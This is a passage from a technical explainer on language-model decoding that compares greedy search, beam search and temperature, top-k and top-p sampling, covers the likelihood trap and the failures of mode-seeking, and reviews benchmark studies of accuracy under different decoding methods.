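This is the temperature formula, with λ as the temperature. The slope of q log q falls to minus infinity as q approaches zero, so raising a token's probability slightly above zero always improves the objective. No token therefore gets a probability of exactly zero.

The result holds in the tree. At λ = 0.5, the greedy distribution (1, 0, 0) has a total of −0.69 and the model's own distribution has −0.47. The temperature distribution (0.60, 0.38, 0.02) has the highest total, −0.43.

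Top-k and top-p come from limiting C to distributions that give zero probability to every token outside S. The same derivation then gives a softmax over S, but the optimisation problem doesn't determine S itself. In *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Ji, Khamis and colleagues (2026) fix S before optimising q, so their account assumes the cut-off that distinguishes top-k from top-p rather than deriving it.

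A different penalty can produce a cut-off by itself. Sparsemax uses half the sum of the squared probabilities, and the solution is:

q(v) = max(s(v) − η, 0) / λ

The constant η again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Any token that scores below η gets a probability of exactly zero. On the tree, with λ = 1, η is −1.30, so A gets 0.61, B gets 0.39 and C gets 0.

Noarov, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models*, derive the top-k cut-off itself. They look for the distribution closest to the model's, but charge a fixed price c for every token it keeps. When the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, sets the distance, the best choice is always to keep the top k tokens and rescale them. The cost of keeping k tokens with a total probability of Z_k is:

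−log Z_k + c × k

On the tree, keeping B as well as A lowers the first term by 0.59, and keeping C lowers it by another 0.11. A penalty per token between 0.11 and 0.59 therefore keeps A and B, while a higher penalty keeps only A, which is greedy search. With a fixed penalty, the number of tokens kept depends on the distribution, so the method behaves more like top-p than like ordinary top-k, where k is fixed.

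### What the single problem establishes

When the penalty is negative entropy, greedy search and sampling for a single token differ only in the penalty's weight, λ. Setting λ = 0 gives greedy search, λ = 1 gives plain sampling, and a very large λ gives a nearly uniform choice among all tokens.

Ji and colleagues also consider a penalty on the KL divergence between q and the model's own distribution. With log-probabilities as scores, the solution is again temperature sampling, with T = λ/(1 + λ). As λ rises from zero, the method moves from greedy search towards plain sampling (T = 1) but never goes past it. Ji and colleagues use the framework to design new samplers, including Best-of-K, which is meant for users who draw several answers.

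An experiment that compares "greedy" with "sampling" therefore compares two points on a scale, and the result depends on how far apart they are. A sampler picks A on the tree 90% of the time at T = 0.1 but 43% of the time at T = 2, so a finding about one setting may not hold for the other.

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* ends with the slogan that decoding "is not a hack; it is optimisation". The mathematics is right, but the slogan means less than it seems to. Almost any distribution solves some optimisation problem, because we can always add a penalty for departing from it. Sampling at T = 2 is as much an optimum as greedy search is, yet it makes improbable tokens more likely. A method can therefore be optimal in this sense without its text being probable, let alone accurate.

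### What a single-token problem leaves out

Drawing from an optimal distribution is still random. At T = 0.5, 38% of runs on the tree start with B. The framework also allows the decoder to take the most likely token of q instead of drawing, but temperature, top-k, top-p and min-p never change which token is most likely, so without the draw all four would become greedy search. Even a sampler that picks the most likely token 99% of the time follows the greedy path for 100 tokens in only 37% of runs.

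Oddly enough, software often carries out the draw itself as a maximisation. Aboulalaâ describes the Gumbel-max trick, which adds independent random noise to every score and takes the largest result:

y_t = argmax_v (z_v / T + G_v), where G_v = −log(−log U_v)

Each U_v is a random number between 0 and 1. In the earlier weather example, the logits are 2 for "cloudy", 1 for "sunny" and 0 for "wet". If the random numbers are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the noisy scores at T = 1 are 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, so "sunny" is chosen. The probability of choosing each token is exactly its softmax probability. The trick is popular because graphics processors can handle all the tokens in parallel without sorting them.

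Beam search doesn't fit the single-token problem. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) leaves it out of its formal account of sampling rules because beam search discards partial texts by the score of the whole sequence so far. On the tree, the single-token problem uses only the first step's scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With these scores and the entropy penalty, no value of λ makes B more likely than A. Beam search with a width of 2 still ends with B-B1, because it keeps both A and B and compares their continuations. We could get the same answer by replacing B's score with that of its best continuation, but we would need a search such as beam search to find that continuation. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* leaves objectives for whole texts to future work.

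Reshaping the distribution one token at a time also changes the relative probabilities of whole texts. Suppose top-k with k = 2 runs at both steps of the tree. It keeps both A-A1 and B-B1, and in the model B-B1 is 1.8 times as probable as A-A1. After A, the method deletes one of three continuations and scales up the other two, while after B it deletes nothing. The final probabilities are 0.40 for B-B1 and 0.32 for A-A1, so the ratio falls to 1.26. *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, by Kempton and Burrell, analyses this effect with tools from ergodic theory, the mathematics of long-run behaviour. Temperature also distorts the relative probabilities of whole texts, so lowering it at each token does not produce the power distribution, which comes from sharpening the model's probabilities for whole texts.

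*Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) tested versions of top-k and top-p that avoid the distortion by rescaling probabilities only once, over whole texts, which preserves the model's ratios between the texts that remain. Most of these versions produced worse text than ordinary top-k and top-p.

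## Why the most probable text is often poor text

More probable text is better up to a point. Language models generally give sensible text a higher probability than nonsense, but the single most probable text is often empty, repetitive or dull.

### A coin that favours heads

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and somebody flips it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is the more likely result of each flip. Its probability is 0.6^100, or about 7 × 10^−23. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of 0.6^60 × 0.4^40, or about 6 × 10^−30, so the all-heads sequence is about eleven million times as probable as any one of them.

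If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but that sequence will almost certainly never occur. Only one sequence is all heads, while about 1.4 × 10^28 sequences have exactly 60 heads. Together, the sequences with between 50 and 70 heads account for about 97% of the probability.

Information theory calls such sequences typical. A sequence y of n outcomes is typical if its average surprisal, or negative log-probability, is close to the entropy H of the source:

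−(1/n) log p(y) ≈ H

A coin that lands heads 60% of the time has an entropy of 0.67 nats per flip. A sequence of 100 flips with 60 heads has an average surprisal of 0.67 nats per flip, while the all-heads sequence, which is the most probable, has only 0.51. As the number of flips grows, nearly all the probability falls on typical sequences, whose average surprisal is close to the entropy, although each one is less probable than the all-heads sequence.

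Sampling text from a language model is like flipping many coins, with the odds changing at each step, so the result is almost never the mode, the single most probable text. Aboulalaâ adds that we shouldn't want the mode anyway, because text that is as predictable as possible at every step carries almost no information.

The coin example alone doesn't prove that second point, since an untypical text can be better than a typical one. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) describes a hypothetical perfect model of good 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling error. A typical sample has about ten errors and only about one in 38,000 has none, but the most probable text has none.

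Whether the mode, the most probable output, is a sensible target depends on the task. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who wins a prize only for guessing all 100 flips correctly should guess all heads, while someone faking a convincing record of the flips should write down about 60 heads in an irregular order. Aboulalaâ explains that the mode is the best choice when an exact match scores 1 and everything else scores 0. That scoring rule suits arithmetic, but it is a poor way to judge a translation or a story because many different outputs can be good.

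### Exact search in translation

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used exact search to find a translation model's most probable German version of each of 2,169 English news sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty.

| Search method | Share of sentences where it missed the mode | Length relative to human translation | BLEU |
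|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 73.6% | 1.02 | 29.3 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 57.7% | 1.00 | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 0.06 | 2.1 |

BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Beam search with a beam of 10 found more probable translations than greedy search, and they were slightly better. The mode, which is the single most probable translation, was far worse.

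The mode was empty most often for long sentences, including almost all of those with more than 40 tokens. A larger and better model still had an empty mode for 25.8% of sentences.

Much of the loss in quality came from the length of the translations. Stahlberg and Byrne also ran exact search with the length fixed, on the 48% of sentences where this was feasible. When they used the length of the beam search output, exact search and beam search both scored 37.0. When they used the length of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9, though a real system would not have that length in advance. Choosing the most probable translation therefore did not reduce quality when the length was suitable.

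Requiring translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source did not work, because many were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long.

### How little probability the mode holds

The empty translation can be the most probable output and still be very rare. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from models that translated between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala. For the English-German test sentences, the distinct translations drawn covered only 7% to 9% of the total probability on average. For Nepali and Sinhala, where training data was scarce, they covered less than 1%.

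The beam search output appeared among the 1,000 draws for fewer than half of the English and German test sentences. The empty translation appeared for 3% to 33% of test sentences, depending on the language pair, and usually only once.

Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode, the single most probable translation, is "essentially arbitrary", and that researchers had wrongly blamed the models for faults caused by searching for it. To support this, they report that random samples matched human translations more closely than beam search output did, in length and in the words and word pairs used.

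Beam search still scored higher than a single random sample on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, averaging 28.6 across the test sets compared with 22.4. From English to German, the scores were 34.9 and 20.5. Eikema and Aziz recommend drawing many samples rather than one, and choosing the sample most similar to the rest.

The most probable text can be good even if its probability is small. If a thousand good translations shared the probability equally, each would have only 0.1%, and any of them would be acceptable. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on fine-tuning and applying language models, accepts that the mode (the most probable text) is inadequate but looks for the cause of bad modes instead of relying on their small probability to explain them.

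### Repetition in ordinary text

In open-ended writing, the usual fault of highly probable text is repetition. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens. They measured how probable each text was under the model using perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprisal per token. A perplexity of 12 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. They also counted how many texts ended with the same phrase three or more times in a row.

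| Text | Perplexity | Share ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

These perplexities correspond to a typical token probability of about 0.67 for greedy text and 0.08 for human text. Beam search looped less than greedy search, but largely because wider beams produced shorter texts. At widths of 64 and above, the model tended to stop immediately.

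One prompt described a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with a width of 32 began a plausible sentence about a published study, then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Plain sampling avoided this repetition but produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros".

The model gave the human text a far lower probability than the beam search output, so a better search wouldn't have found it. Holtzman and colleagues observe that human writing rarely stays predictable for long and keeps moving to less probable words that carry more information. They suggest that this is a basic property of language, citing the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers avoid stating the obvious. If so, the most probable text from larger models with the same training objective would also be poor.

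### The likelihood trap

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) directly tested how a text's probability relates to its quality. They gave GPT-2 an opening and generated 100 continuations that ranged from very improbable to very probable. Crowdworkers rated each one on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". All the continuations were the same length, so the bias towards short texts could not affect the result.

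Quality ratings rose with probability over much of the range, then fell, and the most probable continuations were of very low quality. Zhang and colleagues named this the likelihood trap.

Text with too low a probability was also poor. In a second experiment, crowdworkers rated nearly 10,000 continuations of 48 openings and gave their lowest ratings to text sampled directly from the model. Zhang and colleagues, like Hewitt and colleagues, attribute this to the training objective.

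They also give the example of "I don't know", which is a reasonable reply and common enough in conversation that a model should give it a fairly high probability. But a chatbot that always gave this reply would be useless, because a reply can be common without being what the other person needs.

The continuations were only 30 tokens long, and the raters judged their general quality. The experiment therefore shows that the most probable writing can be bad, but not at what point a factual answer becomes less accurate.

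### Many good texts, a few bad ones

One reason the most probable text can be poor is that probability is divided among all the good texts. "Hola" can be translated as "Hello", "Hello there" or "Greetings", and each wording gets part of the total. A long answer has far more good wordings, so each one can be less probable than an empty output, which can be written in only one way.

Yoshida and colleagues show that this can give even a perfectly trained model a bad mode. Suppose there are N equally good texts, but a small share ε of the training examples are errors, divided equally among ten bad texts. Each good text then has a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/10. A bad text is the mode whenever:

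ε/10 > (1 − ε)/N

Suppose that all good texts are equally likely and that errors in the training data are spread evenly over ten bad texts. If a short sentence has 20 good translations, a bad translation becomes the most probable output, or mode, only when the error rate is above one in three. A scientific paper might have 2^100 possible good abstracts, and an error rate of 8 × 10^−30 is then enough. If one training abstract in a trillion were bad, the mode would be a bad abstract, although sampling would produce one only once in a trillion draws.

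This also explains why long sentences fared worst in translation. As sentences get longer, the number of good translations grows very quickly, so each one becomes less probable. Yoshida and colleagues found that the empty translation also becomes less probable, but much more slowly.

They confirmed the pattern by finding exact modes for 1,000 instructions with three versions of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model. The base model's mode was empty for 70.7% of the instructions. The share was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions trained further to follow instructions. Other modes had different faults, such as repeating the prompt.

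Most of the instructions for which the base model had a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer. For Alpaca and Guanaco, the instructions with empty modes were generally open-ended. So the mode is least likely to break down on closed-ended questions, where the usual advice recommends looking for it. (An answer that isn't empty can still be wrong, of course.)

Removing the bad texts can reveal good ones that are nearly as probable. Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable twelve-token translation of a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people". The empty translation was about five times as probable. In general, when they fixed the length at enough tokens, the most probable translations were nearly always fluent and relevant.

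In one experiment, a classifier guided beam search on the base LLaMA model by estimating whether a partial text would become a good answer. Human raters preferred the guided output in 55.0% of comparisons and ordinary beam search in 30.5%, and the rest were ties. The classifier had learned from a separate model of answer quality, so the improvement did not come from probability alone.

### Is the trained model at fault?

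GPT-2 got stuck in loops, which errors in the data don't easily explain. Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase appears, the model gives it a higher probability of appearing again. This happened with the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. Greedy search can leave such a loop only if another token becomes more probable, whereas sampling can leave it by chance.

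Many researchers blame the model for this rather than the search. According to Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, the main fault is the standard training objective. It rewards a good fit to the whole distribution and puts little weight on which token ranks first, which is all that greedy search uses. It also trains the model to continue human text, so the model never learns to recover from its own mistakes.

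Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty for giving certain tokens a high probability:

loss = −log p(x_t) − α Σ_c log(1 − p(c))

Here x_t is the correct next token, α sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum runs over the unwanted tokens c, which are all the tokens that have already appeared in the passage except the correct one. With α = 1, an unwanted token adds 0.11 to the loss if its probability is 0.1, but 2.30 if its probability is 0.9.

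In a second stage, the model generates its own continuations by greedy search, and the penalty applies to tokens in repeated phrases. This stage took only 1,500 training updates.

Welleck and colleagues tested the method on a model trained on Wikipedia articles. They measured the share of four-word sequences in a continuation that duplicated earlier ones:

| Text | Standard training | Unlikelihood training, both stages |
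|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 44.2% | 5.8% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 52.3% | 1.3% |
| Human | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The model's perplexity on human text rose only slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7. Two models can therefore predict human text almost equally well but behave very differently under greedy or beam search.

When both models used beam search, crowdworkers preferred the new model's output to the standard model's in 82% of comparisons. They also preferred the new model's beam search output to top-p sampling from the standard model in 59% of comparisons, but this result was not statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers had the same preference in 83% of comparisons, which was statistically significant.

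An optimisation-based method doesn't have to produce loops if the model gives repetition a low enough probability. This is good evidence that the loops depend on training. But it doesn't prove that the original training objective caused them, because the new objective penalises repetition directly and could remove loops whatever their cause.

Even a perfect model's top predictions would favour common outcomes, which also weakens part of the case against the standard objective. Welleck and colleagues found that the model's top prediction was a word from the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word, and that the top predictions included far fewer different words. But a perfect model of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time would have heads as its top prediction for every flip. Some of the gap that Welleck and colleagues found would likewise remain in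 a perfect language model.

The probability that the penalty takes from one token also has to go to others. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises the first stage because it can make irrelevant tokens more probable. In Welleck and colleagues' own derivation, with α = 1, if an unwanted token has a probability above 0.5, the update raises the scores of all the other tokens, including irrelevant ones.

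Unlikelihood training addresses one failure, repetition, but Yoshida and colleagues' argument about shared probability applies even to a perfectly trained model. A better model can therefore reduce the problem, but it can't guarantee that the most probable text will be good.

### Why a narrow beam can beat exact search

A narrow beam often produces better translations than exact search because it misses the most probable translation. Translation quality on one English–German test peaked at a beam width of 10, and wider beams produced translations that were too short, according to the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019). Murray and Chiang found that a beam of ordinary width drops the empty translation at the first step.

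Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, offer a more general explanation. They treat beam search as an exact solution to a different problem, one that balances probability against a penalty. For greedy search, the problem is:

maximise log p(y | x) − λ Σ_t (u_t(y_t) − min_v u_t(v))²

Here u_t(v) is the surprisal of token v at step t, so the penalty grows whenever the text uses a token less probable than the best available. The solution is the mode when λ = 0 and the greedy text when λ is large enough. A similar penalty on sets of partial texts gives beam search.

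In the earlier A/B/C tree, the mode is B-B1, with a log-probability of −1.02, and the greedy text is A-A1, with −1.61. Choosing B first has 0.22 more surprisal than choosing A, so B-B1 receives a penalty of 0.05λ. The greedy text therefore scores higher when λ is above about 12.

An exact search will accept a very surprising token if it makes the rest of the text highly probable. The empty translation is an extreme case, since stopping at once is surprising but adds no further surprisal. In the Thai bombing example, the empty translation had a surprisal of 7.91 in a single step. The twelve-token translation had a higher total, 9.60, but an average of only 0.80 per token. A narrow beam discards texts with a large early surprise before low surprisal in later tokens can make up for it.

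Meister and colleagues connect this to uniform information density, a theory in cognitive science that people prefer to spread information evenly through a sentence. For example, many people find "How big is the family that you cook for?" better with "that" than without it. The extra word signals that a clause is coming, so the next word doesn't have to both introduce the clause and begin its content.

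One test of this idea added penalties for uneven or high surprisal to the search. On English–French translation, ordinary beam search scored 36.4 BLEU at a beam width of 5, 32.8 at 100 and 14.7 at 500. With the better-performing penalties, the score at a width of 500 stayed at about 36. Translations with more even surprisal also tended to score higher.

The experiments support avoiding large surprises more clearly than evenness itself. The two penalties that measured evenness most directly, one on the variance of surprisal and one on changes in surprisal between neighbouring tokens, worked least well. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because they don't also penalise high surprisal.

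Evenness can't explain good open-ended writing either. A loop is extremely even, because after a few repetitions every token is almost certain. In Holtzman and colleagues' comparison, the token probabilities of human text varied much more than those of beam search output. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that the theory applies only to sentences with the same content. Candidate translations have roughly the same content because they share a source sentence, but continuations of a story do not.

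### Newer models

*Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-8B, a model released in 2025, to rank the possible next tokens at about 100,000 points in Wikipedia articles. The human writers often chose tokens ranked third to twelfth or lower, while common samplers chose the top two much more often than the writers did. The paper also cites *The Truncation Blind Spot*, which found across five open models that common cut-off rules would exclude 8% to 18% of the tokens people chose.

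This agrees with Holtzman and colleagues' observation that human text is not the most probable text. But deleting the tail of unlikely tokens causes part of the gap between people and samplers, because it gives more probability to the top tokens. The comparison also left out beam search.

Ding and colleagues propose raising the scores of tokens that suit the context and lowering those of words, such as "the", that are common everywhere. They also penalise recent repetition. They report more varied and coherent writing, and better accuracy on reasoning tasks, particularly at high temperatures. However, their formula multiplies the model's original scores by 1 + α, where α is the strength of the adjustment. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature, which may account for some of the gain in accuracy.

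The other results come from older models. The exact searches used models from 2023 or earlier, and the likelihood trap and Holtzman and colleagues' measurements of loops are based on GPT-2. Further training seems to help, since Alpaca and Guanaco had far fewer empty modes than the base LLaMA model, and aligned Llama 2 models repeated themselves less under greedy search. The most probable answer from a 2026 chatbot may therefore be empty or repetitive less often than these results suggest.

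## Accuracy on tasks with a checkable answer

A short proof supports greedy search when each question has one right answer and the model answers in a single token. The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 30% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.3 are correct.

Greedy search always returns the most probable answer, so its expected accuracy is the largest probability, averaged over the questions:

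greedy accuracy = E[max_v p(v)]

Plain sampling returns answer v with probability p(v), and v is then right with probability p(v), so each answer contributes p(v)²:

sampling accuracy = E[Σ_v p(v)²]

The second quantity is never larger than the first. In each square, we can replace one of the two factors by the largest probability, which can only increase the sum:

Σ_v p(v)² ≤ max_v p(v) × Σ_v p(v) = max_v p(v)

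Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each answer is correct with that probability. Greedy search is right 50% of the time, and sampling is right 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 38% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 is right 42% of the time. Greedy search and plain sampling are equally accurate only if all answers with nonzero probability are equally probable, which includes the case where the model is certain of one answer.

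Greedy search is at least as accurate as sampling whenever the model's top answer is also the one most likely to be right, even if the model isn't fully calibrated. This is because the accuracy of sampling is a weighted average of the answers' chances of being right, and a weighted average can't exceed its largest value.

### Where the proof stops applying

Poor calibration can shrink the advantage of greedy search or reverse it. For example, a model might answer yes-or-no questions and always give one of the two answers a probability of 0.7. If the model is calibrated, that answer is right 70% of the time, so greedy search scores 70% and sampling scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. If that answer is right half the time, both methods score 50%. If it is right 40% of the time, greedy search scores 40% and sampling scores 46%.

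It is hard to say how well real models meet this condition, partly because a longer answer has no single obvious confidence score. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) examined 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that their measured reliability can depend on how the evaluator normalises token confidence.

When an answer has several tokens, greedy search may miss the most probable one. In the A/B/C tree, greedy search returned a text with a probability of 0.20, while the average probability of a sampled text was about 0.23. If each text in the tree gave a different answer and the model was calibrated over whole texts, these probabilities would equal the two methods' accuracies, so sampling would be more accurate.

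Intermediate steps weaken the argument further, since many chains of thought can lead to the same answer. Suppose one chain has a probability of 0.3 and ends in "12", and seven others have a probability of 0.1 each and end in "15". The most probable chain gives "12", although the model's total probability for "15" is 0.7. If these totals are calibrated, choosing the most probable chain is right 30% of the time and sampling is right 58% of the time. (A majority vote over many samples would usually find "15".)

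In their breakdancing experiment, Dhar and colleagues made ten comparisons between greedy search and sampling. In five, the model only had to name the move, and greedy search had the higher test accuracy in four of them. In the other five, the model had to write a description of the move before naming it, and greedy search led in only two. Sampling led by a wide margin twice, both times in this second group. Ten comparisons don't prove much, but this is the pattern we would expect.

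### Translation and summaries in 2022

*On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* compared eight decoding methods on translation, summarisation, dialogue, stories and free text, using models built or adapted for each task. In German-to-English translation, beam search with a width of 5 scored 41.0 BLEU and greedy search scored 40.1. Top-p sampling scored 29.4, top-k 27.6 and plain sampling 17.4.

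For the other tasks, five people rated each of 200 outputs per method on an eight-point scale. Their ratings of news summaries, which covered accuracy and overall quality, averaged 5.2 for beam search, higher than for the human-written summaries. Greedy search averaged 3.7, below top-k (4.3) and top-p (4.0) sampling. On measures of word overlap, however, greedy search scored higher than both sampling methods.

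In dialogue, greedy search and beam search ranked close together and above the sampling methods. In stories, the order reversed, and the best text from a deterministic method nearly always ranked below the worst sampled text. With the larger of two GPT-2 models, 98% of the greedy stories ended in a repeated phrase.

The researchers concluded that searching for probable text helps more when the input constrains the output more tightly. This is consistent with the idea that search works well when a model is calibrated and the task has one best answer, but the size of the gap in translation also depends on the sampler. They used a top-k of 30 and a top-p of 0.85, which can easily produce an odd word. A lower temperature would have brought the sampled translations closer to the greedy ones.

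### Llama 2 with tuned settings

*A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* repeated the comparison with general-purpose models. Its main experiments tested eight deterministic and six sampling methods on Llama-2-7B, a base model, and Llama-2-7B-Chat, its aligned version. The tasks included school mathematics problems (GSM8K), short programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP) and everyday questions (CommonsenseQA).

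| Task | Model | Greedy search | Beam search | Temperature | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Base | 13.9 | 17.2 | 16.3 | 13.0 |
| GSM8K | Chat | 24.8 | 28.8 | 25.5 | 24.3 |
| HumanEval | Base | 12.8 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 9.2 |
| HumanEval | Chat | 12.8 | 14.0 | 14.6 | 13.4 |
| MBPP | Base | 17.8 | 19.4 | 17.2 | 14.8 |
| MBPP | Chat | 17.2 | 21.6 | 20.0 | 17.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | Base | 62.9 | 64.4 | 63.7 | 56.5 |
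| CommonsenseQA | Chat | 50.6 | 53.0 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| German–English (BLEU) | Base | 28.8 | 30.1 | 28.6 | 22.7 |

Beam search beat greedy search on eight of the base model's eleven closed-ended datasets, so searching for more probable text usually improved the score on these tasks. The exceptions were the two news summarisation datasets and English-to-Chinese translation.

Greedy search performed worse than its reputation suggests. With the base model, it scored higher than temperature sampling on six of the eleven closed-ended datasets and lower on the other five. With the chat model, temperature sampling scored higher on all twelve datasets, including the open-ended ones.

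But this comparison is unfair to greedy search. The researchers tried nine temperatures, from 0.1 to 0.9, and reported the best one for each dataset, whereas greedy search has nothing to tune. Picking the best of nine noisy scores tends to overstate a method's accuracy, and several of the leads are tiny. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the chat model's lead is three problems.

A user who doesn't know the task in advance has to use one temperature throughout. When the researchers did this, temperature sampling's average score relative to the best result on each dataset fell by 11.6% for the base model and 3.9% for the chat model. The best temperatures were often 0.1 or 0.2, where sampling usually picks the same token as greedy search. These results suggest that nearly greedy sampling does about as well as greedy search on these tasks, while the more random samplers do worse on the base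 model.

Alignment narrowed the gaps between decoding methods. On MBPP, the fourteen methods ranged from 7.8% to 21.2% with the base model, but from 16.0% to 21.6% with the chat model. On GSM8K, the standard deviation of the scores as a share of their mean fell from 23% with the base model to 6% with the chat model, and was 2% with the 70-billion-parameter chat model. With that larger model, beam search scored 50.9% on GSM8K, slightly below greedy search at 51.9%.

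This is probably because alignment concentrates the model's probability on fewer tokens. The average entropy of the next-token distribution on GSM8K was 1.05 for the smaller base model and 0.27 for its chat version. When the top token has nearly all the probability, a sampler rarely picks a different one.

### Facts, instructions and likeness to human text

The study also tested three abilities that a simple answer key can't measure. One was factual accuracy, measured by FActScore, the share of individual factual statements in a text that are correct. With the chat model, beam search scored highest, at 47.8%, and the next two methods were also deterministic. The researchers concluded that deterministic methods tend to produce fewer hallucinations.

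Beam search and some other deterministic methods had an advantage, but greedy search did not. It scored 44.7%, just below tuned temperature sampling (45.1%) and top-p (44.8%), and two other samplers scored above 46%. The scores fell in a narrow range, apart from one method that often failed to stop generating text.

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. Greedy search won 76.4% of its comparisons, the third-lowest result, and top-p won 78.0%. The best method, at 81.2%, was contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that are much more probable under the main model than under a weaker one. Contrastive decoding is deterministic, but it isn't designed to find the most probable text, so its success is little evidence for optimising for probability.

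MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, on a scale up to 100. On news articles from the base model, greedy search scored 40.1, beam search 41.3 and temperature sampling 95.4. One deterministic method that penalises repetition scored 98.4, so random choice was not the only way to prevent the loops. The chat model's articles scored 58.3 with greedy search, higher than the base model's but well below the 83.8 they scored with temperature sampling.

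### Multiple choice against written answers

*The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) tested the common advice to lower the temperature for problems with right answers. GPT-3.5 answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics, ten times each, at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.403). A smaller exam of 100 questions also showed no significant effect for any of nine models. GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped quickly above a temperature of 1.0 and reached zero at about 1.6.

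Two of the ten subject exams, one on legal reasoning and one on mathematics, showed a significant difference. This happened because a model at temperature 0 tends to get a question right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten, while sampling gives mixed results. Scores on individual questions therefore changed, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

The result is weaker evidence than it sounds that temperature has no effect on accuracy. Most of the nine models became slightly less accurate as the temperature rose, and a difference of a few points can easily go undetected on a 100-question exam. Renze and Guven also used a test that treats the scores at different temperatures as independent samples, although they came from the same questions. This makes a small, steady decline harder to detect.

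Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, found much larger effects when models had to write out a solution. They compared one greedy run with the average of repeated runs of plain sampling at a temperature of 1.0. They used 128 sampled runs for GSM8K and HumanEval, and 32 for MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Model | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval, sampled | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, sampled | MMLU-Redux, greedy | MMLU-Redux, sampled |
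|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 82.6 | 82.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.5 | 31.8 | 67.6 | 64.4 | 47.8 | 50.7 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 64.6 | 49.3 | 85.4 | 81.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 |

Greedy search did best on both GSM8K and HumanEval for all seven models in the main comparison. On HumanEval, Llama-3-8B scored higher with greedy search than in any of its 128 sampled runs, whose best and worst scores were 18.3 points apart.

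The harm is greatest for programs because a single wrong token can break them. A wrong word in an explanation matters less when the marker grades only the final answer letter, which probably explains why multiple-choice scores barely changed in either study.

Sampling scored higher on AlpacaEval for six of the seven models, mostly by a point or less. Song and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's questions are easier and more open-ended.

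Sampling also lowered accuracy less in larger Qwen2 models. On GSM8K, the half-billion-parameter model scored 31.7% with greedy search and 14.3% with sampling, while the 7-billion-parameter model scored 83.5% and 72.0%. This agrees with the Llama 2 results, where larger models depended less on the decoding method.

One example in the paper shows that marking only the final answer can give credit to faulty reasoning. A boy pays $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents won't sign him up again if the classes he attends cost more than $10 each. The task is to find how many he can miss. Qwen2-7B's greedy solution gave the correct answer, 4, while 89% of its sampled solutions were wrong. But the greedy solution reached 4 by calculating a price of $6 per class, subtracting 6 from 10, and treating the result as a number of classes. The boy has to attend at least six classes to bring the price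 down to $10 each, so he can miss four.

The Llama 2 study and this one tested different samplers, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether sampling hurts accuracy. One used the best of nine temperatures below 1.0, and the other used 1.0 throughout. Both results are compatible with the idea that, in models of that period, a little randomness made little difference but a lot damaged long answers.

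### Sweeps from late 2025 and 2026

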